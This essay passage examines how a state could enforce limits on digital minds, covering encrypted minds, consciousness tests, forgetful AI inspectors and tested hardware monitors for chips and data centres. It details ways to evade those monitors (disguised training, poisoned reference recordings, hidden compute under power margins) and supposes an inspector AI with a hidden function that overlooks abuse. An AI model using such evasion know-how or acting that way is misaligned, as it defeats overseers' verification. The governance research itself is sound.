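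Encryption slows some simpler programs much less. *Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption* (Kun, 2026) describes a recommender model, specially adapted for encryption, that takes about 500 milliseconds encrypted and 10 milliseconds unencrypted. This fiftyfold figure understates the slowdown on equal hardware, because the encrypted run used a graphics chip and the unencrypted run used an ordinary processor. Special hardware will reduce the slowdown. According to The Stack, Intel demonstrated a chip in 2026 that does encrypted computing around 5,000 times faster than its best ordinary processors. But the graphics chip in Kun's example was about 600 times faster than a single-threaded processor, so the Intel chip's advantage over other accelerators is probably far smaller than 5,000 times.

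Encrypted computing also takes far more memory. *Rosemary* (2026), a design for doing it inside storage drives, gives the memory overhead as a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 and estimates that the same 8-billion-parameter model could need about 112 terabytes. Unencrypted, the model's parameters fit in 16 gigabytes. Fan and colleagues needed only 58.9 gibibytes on the chip, but they encrypted the user's prompt and left the model itself readable. Someone hiding a mind would want to encrypt the mind itself, which would probably take more memory.

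Encryption that slows a mind by a factor of 10,000 is a poor way to hide it. A mind that could otherwise run at human speed on one accelerator would need ten thousand of them to keep that speed, and a data centre that size is conspicuous. On one accelerator, it would take 27 years to live through a day. Hiding it would also be unprofitable. In Hanson's example, an emulation costs $10 a year and earns $100, so hiding it is profitable only if encryption makes it less than ten times as expensive to run.

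If the overhead ever falls that far, the state could forbid large encrypted computations unless the owner hands over the key. This amounts to the rule about declared software, and it would take a useful form of privacy away from hospitals and banks that want to process confidential data on rented machines.

### A home that nobody else can open

Encryption could also protect a digital mind from whoever controls its hardware. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, starts from the fear that someone could obtain a person's code and run many copies in horrible conditions. His remedy has three steps:

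1. Write a "home", a virtual environment in which the person controls what they see and hear, who can talk to them, and when to pause.
2. Obfuscate the person and the home together. Obfuscation turns a program into one that behaves identically but whose workings nobody can read.
3. Distribute the obfuscated version and destroy the unprotected copies.

Whoever runs the obfuscated program holds only an encrypted record of the person's state. At each step, a controller inside the program checks that the record is genuine, decrypts it, computes the person's next state, and encrypts that. The host can stop the program but can't read or alter the person's thoughts.

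Christiano says obfuscation currently slows a computation by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. He would therefore obfuscate only the controller and run most of the computation under homomorphic encryption, which he guesses might eventually be 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computation. He wouldn't be surprised if further tricks reduced the total slowdown to a factor of 2, though he also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible. He expects the combined method to remain too expensive for most digital people.

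The home also has a weakness that encryption can't fix on an ordinary computer. The host can save the person's state and restart it with a billion different messages until one produces the response he wants. Christiano proposes a small tamper-resistant chip that numbers and signs every message. If the host rewinds the person, the numbers no longer match and the controller stops. A reader of *Secure homes for digital people* asked why digital people wouldn't simply keep physical control of their hardware, and was told that this was "plan A." The same reader also objected that having to retreat entirely into one's home would amount to solitary confinement.

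The protections that keep abusers out of such a home would also stop an inspector from seeing inside an abuser's. Suppose the owner writes a virtual torture chamber and encrypts it together with the victim. The inspector would find an encrypted program that uses a lot of electricity, just as she would if the person inside were content. The best-studied kind of obfuscation makes this worse. By definition, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart. So if the torture chamber and a happy home meet those conditions, both sending out the same cheerful messages, an inspector can't feasibly tell which is which.

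A person who holds the key to her own home can let an inspector in, but a prisoner can't, because someone else holds the key. The law could require every encrypted mind to receive an inspector from time to time, and treat silence as grounds for a full search. But inspectors couldn't tell a frightened recluse from a prisoner, and the search might turn up nothing they could read.

*Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* argues that a victim would probably still have feelings if the computation were encrypted, assuming that ordinary digital minds can be conscious. If a firm encrypts an emulated worker and later decrypts the finished work, the work is the same as a conscious worker would have produced, so it would be odd if nobody had experienced doing it. That remains true if the decryption key is moved away a centimetre at a time, until it is a light-year from the worker.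 Destroying the key at that distance shouldn't make a difference either, since nothing that happens there could affect the worker for a year.

The essay concludes that an encrypted mind with no surviving key is probably conscious, even though nobody could feasibly work out its experiences from the physical state of the machine. Some readers will reject a step in the argument, for example by holding that consciousness fades as the key moves away. If the argument is right, an owner could encrypt a mind and destroy the key, and the police could then do nothing for it except turn it off.

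### There is no agreed test for a mind

Even with every key, an inspector would still have to recognise a mind. Chip and electricity use could show her that a workload was large, but whether it is a mind depends on what a mind is, and philosophers and scientists disagree about that.

Behaviour is a fairly good guide to whether an animal has experiences, because an injured dog that whimpers has a nervous system related to ours. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, points out that a system built to imitate people may produce the same behaviour for different reasons, and that we can't rely on what language models say about their feelings. A dissimilar brain is weak evidence that an animal lacks experiences, but computers differ from us in so many ways that we need a theory of which differences matter.

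Functionalism would make an inspector's job easiest, because she could look for the right organisation whatever the machine is made of. But Shiller argues that a computer might implement the right organisation in the wrong way, and that some features of present hardware and programming might prevent consciousness for this reason. In that case identical software could be conscious on one machine and not on another, so its fingerprint would not show whether it was conscious. He also has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is indeterminate, so in some cases there may be no fact for an inspector to discover.

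A proposal called Access Monitor Prevent (AMP) is meant to work without a complete theory. It would permit an advanced digital system only if a series of small changes could turn it into a normally functioning human brain, or turn such a brain into the system. Each change may replace at most a tenth of the system and must preserve the functional organisation that determines behaviour. The changes must be possible under the laws of nature, but nobody has to carry them out.

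This test is based on the "dancing qualia" argument, which goes back to the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose that a human sees an apple as red, and that the digital system at the other end of the series sees it as green. Somewhere along the series the colour has to flip. Engineers could then switch a single subject back and forth across that point, and the apple would flicker between red and green for him. But because his organisation stays the same, he would insist that nothing had changed. It is hard to believe that a rational, healthy subject could miss the flicker. The conclusion is that if the digital system is conscious at all, its experiences are much like a human's.

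Once a system has passed the test, its operators watch for the functional signs of human suffering, such as complaints and any patterns neuroscience has linked to pain, and keep it out of those states. Emulations are good candidates for passing, and an inspector could use what doctors and neuroscientists know about people to assess them, which would make her hardest task more manageable. An owner couldn't get around this by deleting an emulation's pain centre, because the altered mind would no longer pass.

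The argument has a gap, because the colour might drift across many steps that are each too small to notice. AMP's advocates acknowledge that it shows only rough similarity. In practice, AMP also excludes nearly everything that today's developers build, since machine-learning systems aren't organised like brains. The proposal doesn't define an "advanced" system, and it leaves open whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, should count as one. If a government decided that it did, it would have to forbid most of the current AI industry. AMP also assumes that developers submit to the test, so an inspector who finds an unfamiliar system in a basement can use AMP to establish only that the system has no permit.

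Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues start from scientific theories of consciousness instead. In a 2023 report and a 2025 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they derive indicators from several of these theories and examine AI systems for each one. One indicator, from global workspace theory, is a limited-capacity store whose contents are broadcast to specialised modules throughout the system. Another, from higher-order theories, is a part that monitors the system's own perceptions. The more indicators a system has, the more seriously one should take the possibility that it is conscious.

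This method can be applied to machine-learning systems, and an inspector with access to the code could do much of the work. But it yields only a degree of confidence, while a criminal court needs a verdict. It also takes functionalism as a working assumption, which people who think consciousness needs biology won't accept. Shiller notes that researchers developed the theories of consciousness for humans and left many details open, so someone has to decide how to extend them to machines. Bostrom and Shulman observe that many of these theories, taken literally, would count extremely simple systems as slightly conscious. An owner who knows the list can also design a system that doesn't meet its criteria.

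For enforcement, a legislature might do better to define the regulated systems by features an inspector can check, such as size, architecture, or whether the system was derived from a brain scan. It would then punish people for running an undeclared system of that type, whether or not the system feels anything. Inspectors could apply this definition, though it would cover some systems that feel nothing and miss some that do feel.

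### The inspector that forgets

All of this requires the inspector to see a great deal, including trade secrets, private letters and the thoughts of the minds themselves. That is why Bostrom and Shulman want an inspector that forgets, and they suggest a digital mind for the job. They cite a 2010 paper by Shulman and pages 171 to 174 of Hanson's *The Age of Em* for the idea. An inspection of the accounting firm might go like this:

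1. The law fixes the question in advance: are more than ten copies running?
2. The authority publishes the inspector's source code, so that the firm and anyone else can study it.
3. The firm and the authority load the inspector onto a sealed machine and confirm that its fingerprint matches the published code.
4. The firm connects the sealed machine to its computers and supplies every key.
5. The inspector reads whatever it likes and may question the accountants.
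6. It sends out one message, "violation" or "no violation".
7. The sealed machine erases the inspector's memory of the visit.

A human inspector who promises to keep a secret will still remember it, whereas here only a single yes or no leaves the building. Even so, the authority shouldn't be free to vary the question. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a million, so an agency that visited daily with a new question could learn a good deal about the firm's clients within a month. The law would also have to fix when the message is sent, because the timing could carry information too.

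Each side has reason to distrust the machine that the inspector runs on. If the firm controls it, the firm can save a copy of the inspector and try one cover-up after another on it until one passes. This is the rewinding attack that worried Christiano. The firm could also connect the inspector to a simulated office with ten accountants. If the authority controls the machine, the firm has only the authority's word that anything gets erased. The access itself is also a risk, because a program that shares hardware with another can sometimes work out the other's secret keys from small differences in timing.

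Publishing the source code helps only people who can understand it. An inspector clever enough to recognise cruelty would probably be a large neural network, and reading its billions of parameters doesn't reveal what it will do in every situation. It might contain a hidden function that overlooks abuse by the government's friends or keeps data it should delete. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this danger in "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties who distrust each other build to enforce an agreement. If the parties build the bot together, the more skilled one may slip in something that the other can't detect. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting the less skilled party design the bot and the more skilled party inspect it, which works only if the less skilled party can design a good enough bot. Citizens facing their own government are usually the less skilled party, though a university or a civil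 liberties group might do the work for them.

False accusations would be common even with an honest and accurate inspector. Suppose the inspector checks a million computers, 100 of which hold an illegal mind, and errs once in a thousand cases. It would flag nearly all of the 100 guilty owners and about 1,000 innocent ones, so roughly ten out of eleven accusations would be false. Having a copy of the inspector recheck the computers wouldn't help much, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

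These errors are harder to correct because the inspector forgets what it saw, so nobody can tell an accused owner what it found. The state could keep the inspector's memories under seal whenever the verdict is "violation", or treat the verdict only as grounds for an ordinary search by people. Either way, only owners whom the inspector clears are guaranteed privacy, and in the example above most of the others are innocent.

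The inspector's own welfare matters too, if it has any. A system able to judge whether another mind is suffering may well be a mind itself, and its job would be to look for torture thousands of times, with its memory erased after each visit. Some people would see the erasure as no worse than forgetting a bad dream, while others would see it as the end of a short life. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, though the consent of a mind built for the job might not mean much. An ordinary program with no plausible claim to consciousness could answer simple questions, such as the number of copies, without raising this problem.

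### Proving compliance without an inspector

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s.

In a common illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. His friend wants to prove that they differ without telling him which is which. The man hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and the friend says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the man that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

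The accounting firm could do something similar with its records, first publishing a fingerprint of its computers' complete log so that it couldn't change the log afterwards. It would then prove mathematically that the log behind the fingerprint shows only registered software and never more than ten accountants at once. The authority would check the proof without seeing the log, so there would be no inspector to vet or corrupt and nothing to erase. For large computations, though, producing such a proof takes far more computing than the original work. Christiano could imagine the overhead of checking an untrusted computation falling closer to a factor of 2 than of 100, but he said he didn't know.

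A zero-knowledge proof also needs a statement that mathematics can express exactly, such as "at most ten copies of this file were running" or "every copy was idle for sixteen hours of its own time". "Nobody in this computer was suffering" doesn't qualify unless someone first reduces suffering to a formula. A digital inspector could use judgement to assess whether anyone was suffering, as a social worker does.

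Both methods depend on the owner for their evidence, so someone still has to find any computers the owner hides. The inspector examines only the computers the firm connects, and the proof covers only the log the firm publishes. If thirty accountants are working on a second set of machines in a rented warehouse, the inspector will truthfully report no violation and the proof will be valid.

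## Tests of monitoring devices on chips and in data centres

Engineers have looked for evidence that a computer's owner can't easily withhold or falsify, such as signatures made by the chips, the time a signal takes to reach them, the electricity they draw, and the data that enters and leaves a building. Nearly all of this work concerns agreements about large AI models. A typical experiment tries to distinguish training, in which a model learns, from inference, in which people use the finished model. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a device can detect a mind.

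Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of computers are what the owner says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. They propose six layers of checks, each of which could verify compliance on its own if fully built. One layer uses security functions inside the chips. Two use equipment outside the chips, namely network taps and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

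Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. A few hundred chips would fall below that threshold but might hold a few hundred digital minds, so a device that works well enough for monitoring AI may be far too coarse to enforce a cap on the number of copies of a mind.

| Method | What it measures | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A chip's identity and the software it has loaded | Exists on some current chips; resistance to tampering is in doubt |
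| Location check | The time a signal takes to reach a chip and return | Prototype and small trials |
| Built-in counters and power probes | A chip's activity | Laboratory tests, mostly on single chips |
| Power meter for a building | Electricity use of a whole data centre | Simulation |
| Re-running samples | Whether recorded results follow from recorded inputs | Laboratory tests with language models |
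| Network tap at the boundary | Data entering and leaving a data centre | Design only |
| Cameras and guarded entrances | Movement of people and hardware | Existing technology |

### Attestation by the chip

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a random number. The chip adds a report of its identity and the software it has loaded, then signs the whole message with its key. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old answer. The report is more useful when combined with secure boot, which lets the chip start only with approved system software, and confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read.

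Attestation could show that an accelerator at the accounting firm had loaded the registered emulator and the registered starting state of one of the ten licensed accountants. It would not cover a machine that the firm kept off the network, so the law would have to treat a registered chip's failure to respond as a reason to investigate.

Baker and colleagues think that on-chip functions could eventually give inspectors the fullest view of what chips do, because a chip could keep traces of its activity for confidential analysis. But they list unsolved technical problems, and an inspector may not trust the company that supplied the chip. Owners might also have to replace older chips that aren't secure enough.

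Attestation is reliable only if the key stays secret, and people with physical access to secure hardware have compromised it before. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. A private owner has fewer resources but can work on his own machine unobserved for as long as he likes.

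The proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is meant to give stronger protection. It would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, perhaps in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. If the firm used a known emulator, the processor might be able to count the accountants in memory. However, the FlexHEG framework is still at an early design stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). None of the experiments below used a FlexHEG, so they don't measure its accuracy or how much it would slow a chip.

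### Finding a chip from signal delay

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, which makes it possible to check roughly where a chip is. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a question and receives the signed answer 10 milliseconds later. The signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed = ½ × 10 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

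The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make the signal travel faster than light in fibre, so a short delay is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a long one is weak evidence that it is far away. The circle in this example also includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so the answer doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore. Even a delay of 1 millisecond, which puts the chip within 100 km, doesn't rule out the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru.

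Measurements from several servers narrow the area, because the chip has to be where all the circles overlap. Cables follow indirect routes and network equipment adds delays, so most circles are larger than they need to be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a statistical alternative. The inspector uses past measurements from each server to estimate how probable each location is for a given delay, then picks the location that best fits the delays from all the servers.

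Engineers have already built a rudimentary prototype for checking the location of Nvidia's H100 chip, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

Researchers have also tested the idea on rented machines. *GeoFINDR* (2025) describes a way to check a cloud computer's claimed location with RIPE Atlas, a public network with about 850 suitable measuring points worldwide. It recommends that anyone putting the method into real use set up their own servers for more control over each check. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a trial with 167 RIPE measuring points placed an Nvidia V100 chip within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It located a newer B200 chip to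 within 44 km. Precision depended mainly on how close the nearest measuring points were.

A computer near the server could still answer for a distant chip. The V100 and B200 trial therefore added a fingerprint based on small timing differences between the parts of each chip. Another chip would not reproduce these differences. The fingerprint gives weaker guarantees than a secure key inside the chip, but it works on rented chips that offer no attestation. Two chips are too few to show how often the method would fail across a large fleet.

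Location checks need not reveal much about the owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a secure device could measure the delays itself and report only that it is in an allowed area.

Location checks would help the authorities enforce a law on digital minds by keeping track of registered hardware. They could reveal that the firm had moved thirty accelerators to another country, but probably not that it had moved them to a warehouse across town, because even checks precise to 44 km can't distinguish between two sites in the same city. They also wouldn't detect the transfer if the firm left every accelerator in place and sent the accountants abroad as files.

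### Telling workloads apart on a chip

Chips already measure their own power use, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether these readings reveal what a chip is doing. They collected nine kinds of reading once a second from nine models of Nvidia chip, ranging from laptop graphics cards to data-centre accelerators. Their data covered 1,404 runs and about 117 chip-hours of AI training, inference and other work such as scientific calculations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

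A classifier trained on these readings distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. Collecting the readings didn't measurably slow the chips. A more detailed method from earlier research, which records the chip's internal operations, made programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

About 3 percent of the runs that weren't training set off a false alarm. At that rate, a single check of 10,000 accelerators doing permitted work would wrongly flag about 300 of them.

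Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their classifier. Over five rounds, they developed 20 families of disguised training and improved the classifier in response. They tested it on each family after training it on all the others. Detection averaged 92.2 percent but was below 90 percent for five families, and the hardest disguises reduced accuracy to between 43 and 87 percent.

The method was less reliable when the researchers trained the classifier on one kind of chip and tested it on another. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent when both were data-centre chips, but a classifier trained on a gaming card often scored below 50 percent on data-centre chips, no better than chance. The classifier did very well on ordinary runs once its training data included the same model of chip. An authority that wanted to find minds on home computers would therefore need examples from many different graphics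 cards.

The owner's software also handles the readings, so a dishonest owner could replace them with false ones unless the hardware prevented it. An outside sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 accelerator and measured the current ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

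Training is recognisable because it includes steps that inference lacks. After running the model, the computer calculates how to improve it and then updates its parameters. The update moves a lot of data but requires comparatively little arithmetic, so the current briefly drops.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 samples in which they disguised training in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of its training data. It caught at least 99 percent of the samples for three of the disguises. For the fourth, which mixed small updates to part of a model with ordinary inference, it caught 48 to 88 percent. A separate rule based on the brief drop in current raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

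These results don't carry over easily to digital minds. If a conscious AI system came out of ordinary training, the probe might detect its creation. Running the finished system would look like inference, which the classifier would report as permitted work. An emulation would keep learning as it ran, as a brain does, but there is no particular reason to expect its current to drop in the same way. Even for AI, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computations grow more alike.

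### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A classifier for digital minds would need recordings of them, and nobody has an emulated human brain to record. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that doesn't need examples of the forbidden activity. The inspector records the current while the chip does the declared work. A program learns the pattern and raises an alarm whenever the current deviates from it.

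Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200. The declared work was idling and inference with a small language model, both reading prompts and generating text. The test day included 188 complete episodes of training, which lasted from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes and were hidden between periods of text generation. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

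This method is more promising for digital minds, because the monitor only checks whether the chip is doing what its owner declared. In the experiment, the alarm was on for 99.8 percent of the time that the chip was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI. If someone ran an emulation on a computer declared for weather forecasting, the monitor might detect the difference even if nobody knew what an emulation's current looks like.

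The monitor would be much less likely to catch the accounting firm, because it analyses the pattern of the current and ignores its overall strength. Unregistered copies of a licensed accountant would do the same kind of computing as the licensed ones, so the pattern of their current might resemble that of declared work. The monitor would also be much less likely to detect cruelty, because an emulation in pain would run on the same emulator as before.

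The owner also has to declare in advance everything the chip will do, including idling. When Kimpson used a reference recording that contained only text generation, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. A data centre that runs the same few programs all day could supply a complete set of recordings, but a university or a household uses its computers in too many ways to do so.

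A dishonest owner could try to spoil the reference recordings. Kimpson used one set of recordings to teach the monitor and another to set its alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings in the second set made the monitor miss the best-disguised run completely, without causing extra false alarms that might have warned the inspector. Someone would therefore have to supervise the recording.

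Kimpson recommends testing the monitor afterwards with examples of forbidden work that closely resemble the declared work. If the law forbids unregistered minds, a realistic test would require running one, so the authorities would need a legal exemption and perhaps a volunteer.

### Measuring a whole building

Clamping a probe on every accelerator gives inspectors detailed evidence but requires access to each one. A meter on the main power supply would be simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the readings from such a meter. In large training runs, many chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The building's power use rises and falls at the same rate, although that rate drifts as chips slow down or speed up.

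The researchers wrote a program that follows this wandering rhythm. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. It hid up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the program still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs over a day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to produce an equally good model.

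All the power readings came from a mathematical model, so the detection rates are predictions about real data centres. The simulation also left out batteries large enough to smooth the power use completely, and such batteries would erase the signal.

The program detects the rhythm, so other computing with a similar cycle can trigger it too. An emulation spread over many chips might also have a rhythm, but probably a much faster one. If it advanced in steps of a thousandth of a second and ran at human speed, its chips might exchange results a thousand times a second. The simulated meter took 20 readings a second, far too few to detect that. Minds that each fit on one chip would have no reason to compute in step with one another.

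Inspectors could instead use the electricity meter to gauge how much computing took place. They would estimate how much energy the declared work needs and treat any excess as suspicious. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 accelerators to calculate how much hidden work this method would miss.

The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. It depends on the numbers involved, how precisely the chip represents them, where they are stored and the chip's voltage, and the owner controls all of these. An owner could do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work. Ignoring idle power and cooling, the energy limit on hidden work is

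hidden work ≤ u × (e_max − e_min) / e_hidden

Here u is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, e_max and e_min are the highest and lowest plausible amounts of energy for a declared operation, and e_hidden is the lowest amount for a hidden one. In an invented example, the declared work uses half the capacity, each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, and a hidden operation uses 0.8. The owner could hide work equal to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 25 percent of the machine's capacity, without using more energy than an honest owner might.

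With the measured values, the upper limit on hidden computing in the worst case was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The limit can exceed 100 percent because a chip can perform more operations in the same time if it uses less precise numbers. This is a cautious estimate, and the owner might not be able to hide that much. But the researchers also found a way to schedule the work that would hide at least 41 percent. A power meter alone therefore does little to limit hidden computing.

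If the inspector can also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and if the rules restrict how the owner operates the chips, the limit falls to 5.9 percent. In a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, hidden work could then take up the equivalent of 590 accelerators at full capacity. This margin might be acceptable for an agreement on the largest AI models. But if one accelerator is enough to run an emulation, the same margin could allow 590 unregistered minds.

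### Re-running samples of declared work

Re-running part of the computation in an owner's logs on a trusted computer is a simple check if the same computation always gives the same result. AI models often give different results when re-run, because computers round numbers off and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests a method in which the inspector and the provider use the same random seed, the starting value that determines a language model's random choices. More than 98 percent of the tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model produces, then match exactly. The inspector measures how far the rest differ from what she expects. In the tests, this almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a cheaper, less precise version within 300 tokens. The provider did no extra computing.

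Zero-knowledge proofs would make re-running unnecessary, but they are still impractical for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that, by extrapolation, would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced results down to the last digit by using the same model of chip, the same software and the same number of requests processed together. This failed only for a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. He also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and predicts the rounding of several Nvidia chips, so the inspector doesn't need identical hardware. The only extra record the owner has to keep is the number of requests the chip processes together at each step.

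That number could help inspectors find hidden copies. AI systems often process several requests in one batch, and an owner might add one without reporting it. In Cankaya's tests, changing the size of the batch usually changed the rounding of the other results. If the accounting firm ran its ten licensed accountants as a batch and secretly added an eleventh, the rounding in the records of the first ten might reveal it. However, some batch sizes produced identical results, and the differences disappeared when a model was reading texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The firm could also avoid detection by this method if it ran the extra accountants separately.

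Inspectors don't have to repeat everything. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random samples include at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand. An inspector who samples 3,200 records has a 96 percent chance of catching him, however many records there are in total, and she can divide the work among many machines. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that splits a computation into blocks. A customer can re-run each block independently in a secure area of a computer and compare the result with a recorded fingerprint.

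If the computation is a mind, rerunning 3,200 one-minute samples would also repeat about 53 hours of experience, including any suffering. Sampling the records also can't reveal an accountant who was never in them.

### Network taps, cameras and guarded entrances

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Their gateway would compute fingerprints of all the data passing through and send only those to the inspector, while the owner kept the data. The inspector could later demand part of the data and use the fingerprints to check whether the owner had changed it. A separate, secure facility would examine the data so that the inspector wouldn't read it.

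The gateway would also remove places where someone could hide a message. Senders can choose some values in network data freely, and the timing of messages can also carry information, so the gateway would replace these values with random ones and adjust the timing. The owner and the inspector would generate the random numbers jointly, and each could check the equipment that the other relied on.

The design aims to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre. This would help against the accounting firm, because the thirty extra accountants have to send their work to clients. The accounts they produced would pass through the gateway, although the firm could attribute them to the ten licensed accountants unless the inspector compared them with the logs. It would help less against someone who runs a mind for private satisfaction, because they don't have to send anything out.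 The gateway might record the arrival of the mind's file, but the inspector would learn little if the file was encrypted or the mind was created on the premises.

Baker and colleagues suggest that devices approved by both sides could also tap the cables between accelerators and check the traffic against the declared work. They note that nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from this traffic that a cluster ran only the claimed workload. A mind that fits on one accelerator might produce no such traffic.

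Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections instead of analysing them. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips must exchange to train a big model together. This limit would also slow the transfer of minds between groups if the minds' files were large, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from running minds within a group.

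Both the gateway and the connection limits require physical supervision of the building, since otherwise the owner could add another cable. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that no one removes any. Guards at the entrances could look for storage devices that might be used to carry a mind in or out. Cameras can show that a rack still holds the same 64 accelerators as last month, but not what they are computing.

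### How soon the devices could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how soon various methods could be ready. They assumed a hard case, in which a well-funded government was trying to cheat.

- Physical inspections, chip counts and cameras could start immediately if the inspectors were allowed in.
- Limits on the connections between groups of chips would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with access to the building.
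- One version of FlexHEG could probably go through design and testing in less than two years, after which technicians could add it to existing chips.
- Location reports would need new chips or an added processor, and probably better protection against tampering.
- Telling workloads apart by power use would probably be difficult, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the owner's code.
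- Re-running declared work would need a data centre that both sides trusted, which they considered hard to arrange.

They thought most of the methods in their report needed years of research. Baker and colleagues likewise expect people to be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until there is substantial progress, though they outline a plausible solution to every problem they identify. They regard whistleblower programmes and interviews as the easiest layers to put in place in the meantime.

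The 2026 experiments make workload classification look more feasible than it did in 2024, at least on a single chip and against the disguises that researchers have tried. The network gateway might also be quick to build. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. A device that could handle all of a large data centre's traffic would be a bigger project.

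A government enforcing a law on digital minds at home would have some advantages over the inspectors in these studies. It could order companies to install devices and let officials in, and it would usually face firms or individuals with fewer resources than a state. But it would first have to know where the hardware was. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory, because secret data centres may be hard to find and only a few companies make the chips. This could work as long as digital minds need such chips. Most proposals for monitoring AI don't cover gaming computers, and nobody has yet tested these methods on a mind small enough to run on one.

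## Estimating hidden digital workers and hidden projects from outside

A monitoring device reports only on the machine it is attached to. To find other machines, or to enforce restrictions without devices, the authorities would have to use evidence they can collect from outside: the work a firm sells, the electricity it uses, the heat its buildings give off, the chips it has bought and the people it employs. Workforce estimation uses this evidence to look for undeclared digital workers and covert projects.

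### Inferring digital workers from a firm's output

For a business, the calculation is a subtraction:

undeclared workers = output / output per worker − declared workers

The accounting firm has six human employees and ten registered copies, and it keeps the books of a thousand clients. An official who assumes that one accountant normally handles 20 clients would calculate that the work needs 50 accountants, so 34 are undeclared, which is close to the true number of 30. But an official who assumes 40 clients per accountant would estimate 9 undeclared accountants, and one who assumes 62.5 would estimate none.

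A firm's output shows how much thinking went into its work, but not how many digital minds did it. For human accountants, officials could get a fair benchmark of output per worker by surveying other firms, because a person can work only so many hours a day. A digital accountant runs at whatever speed its owner pays for. If hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson estimates, one accountant at thirty times human speed costs about as much as thirty at human speed and produces the same books.

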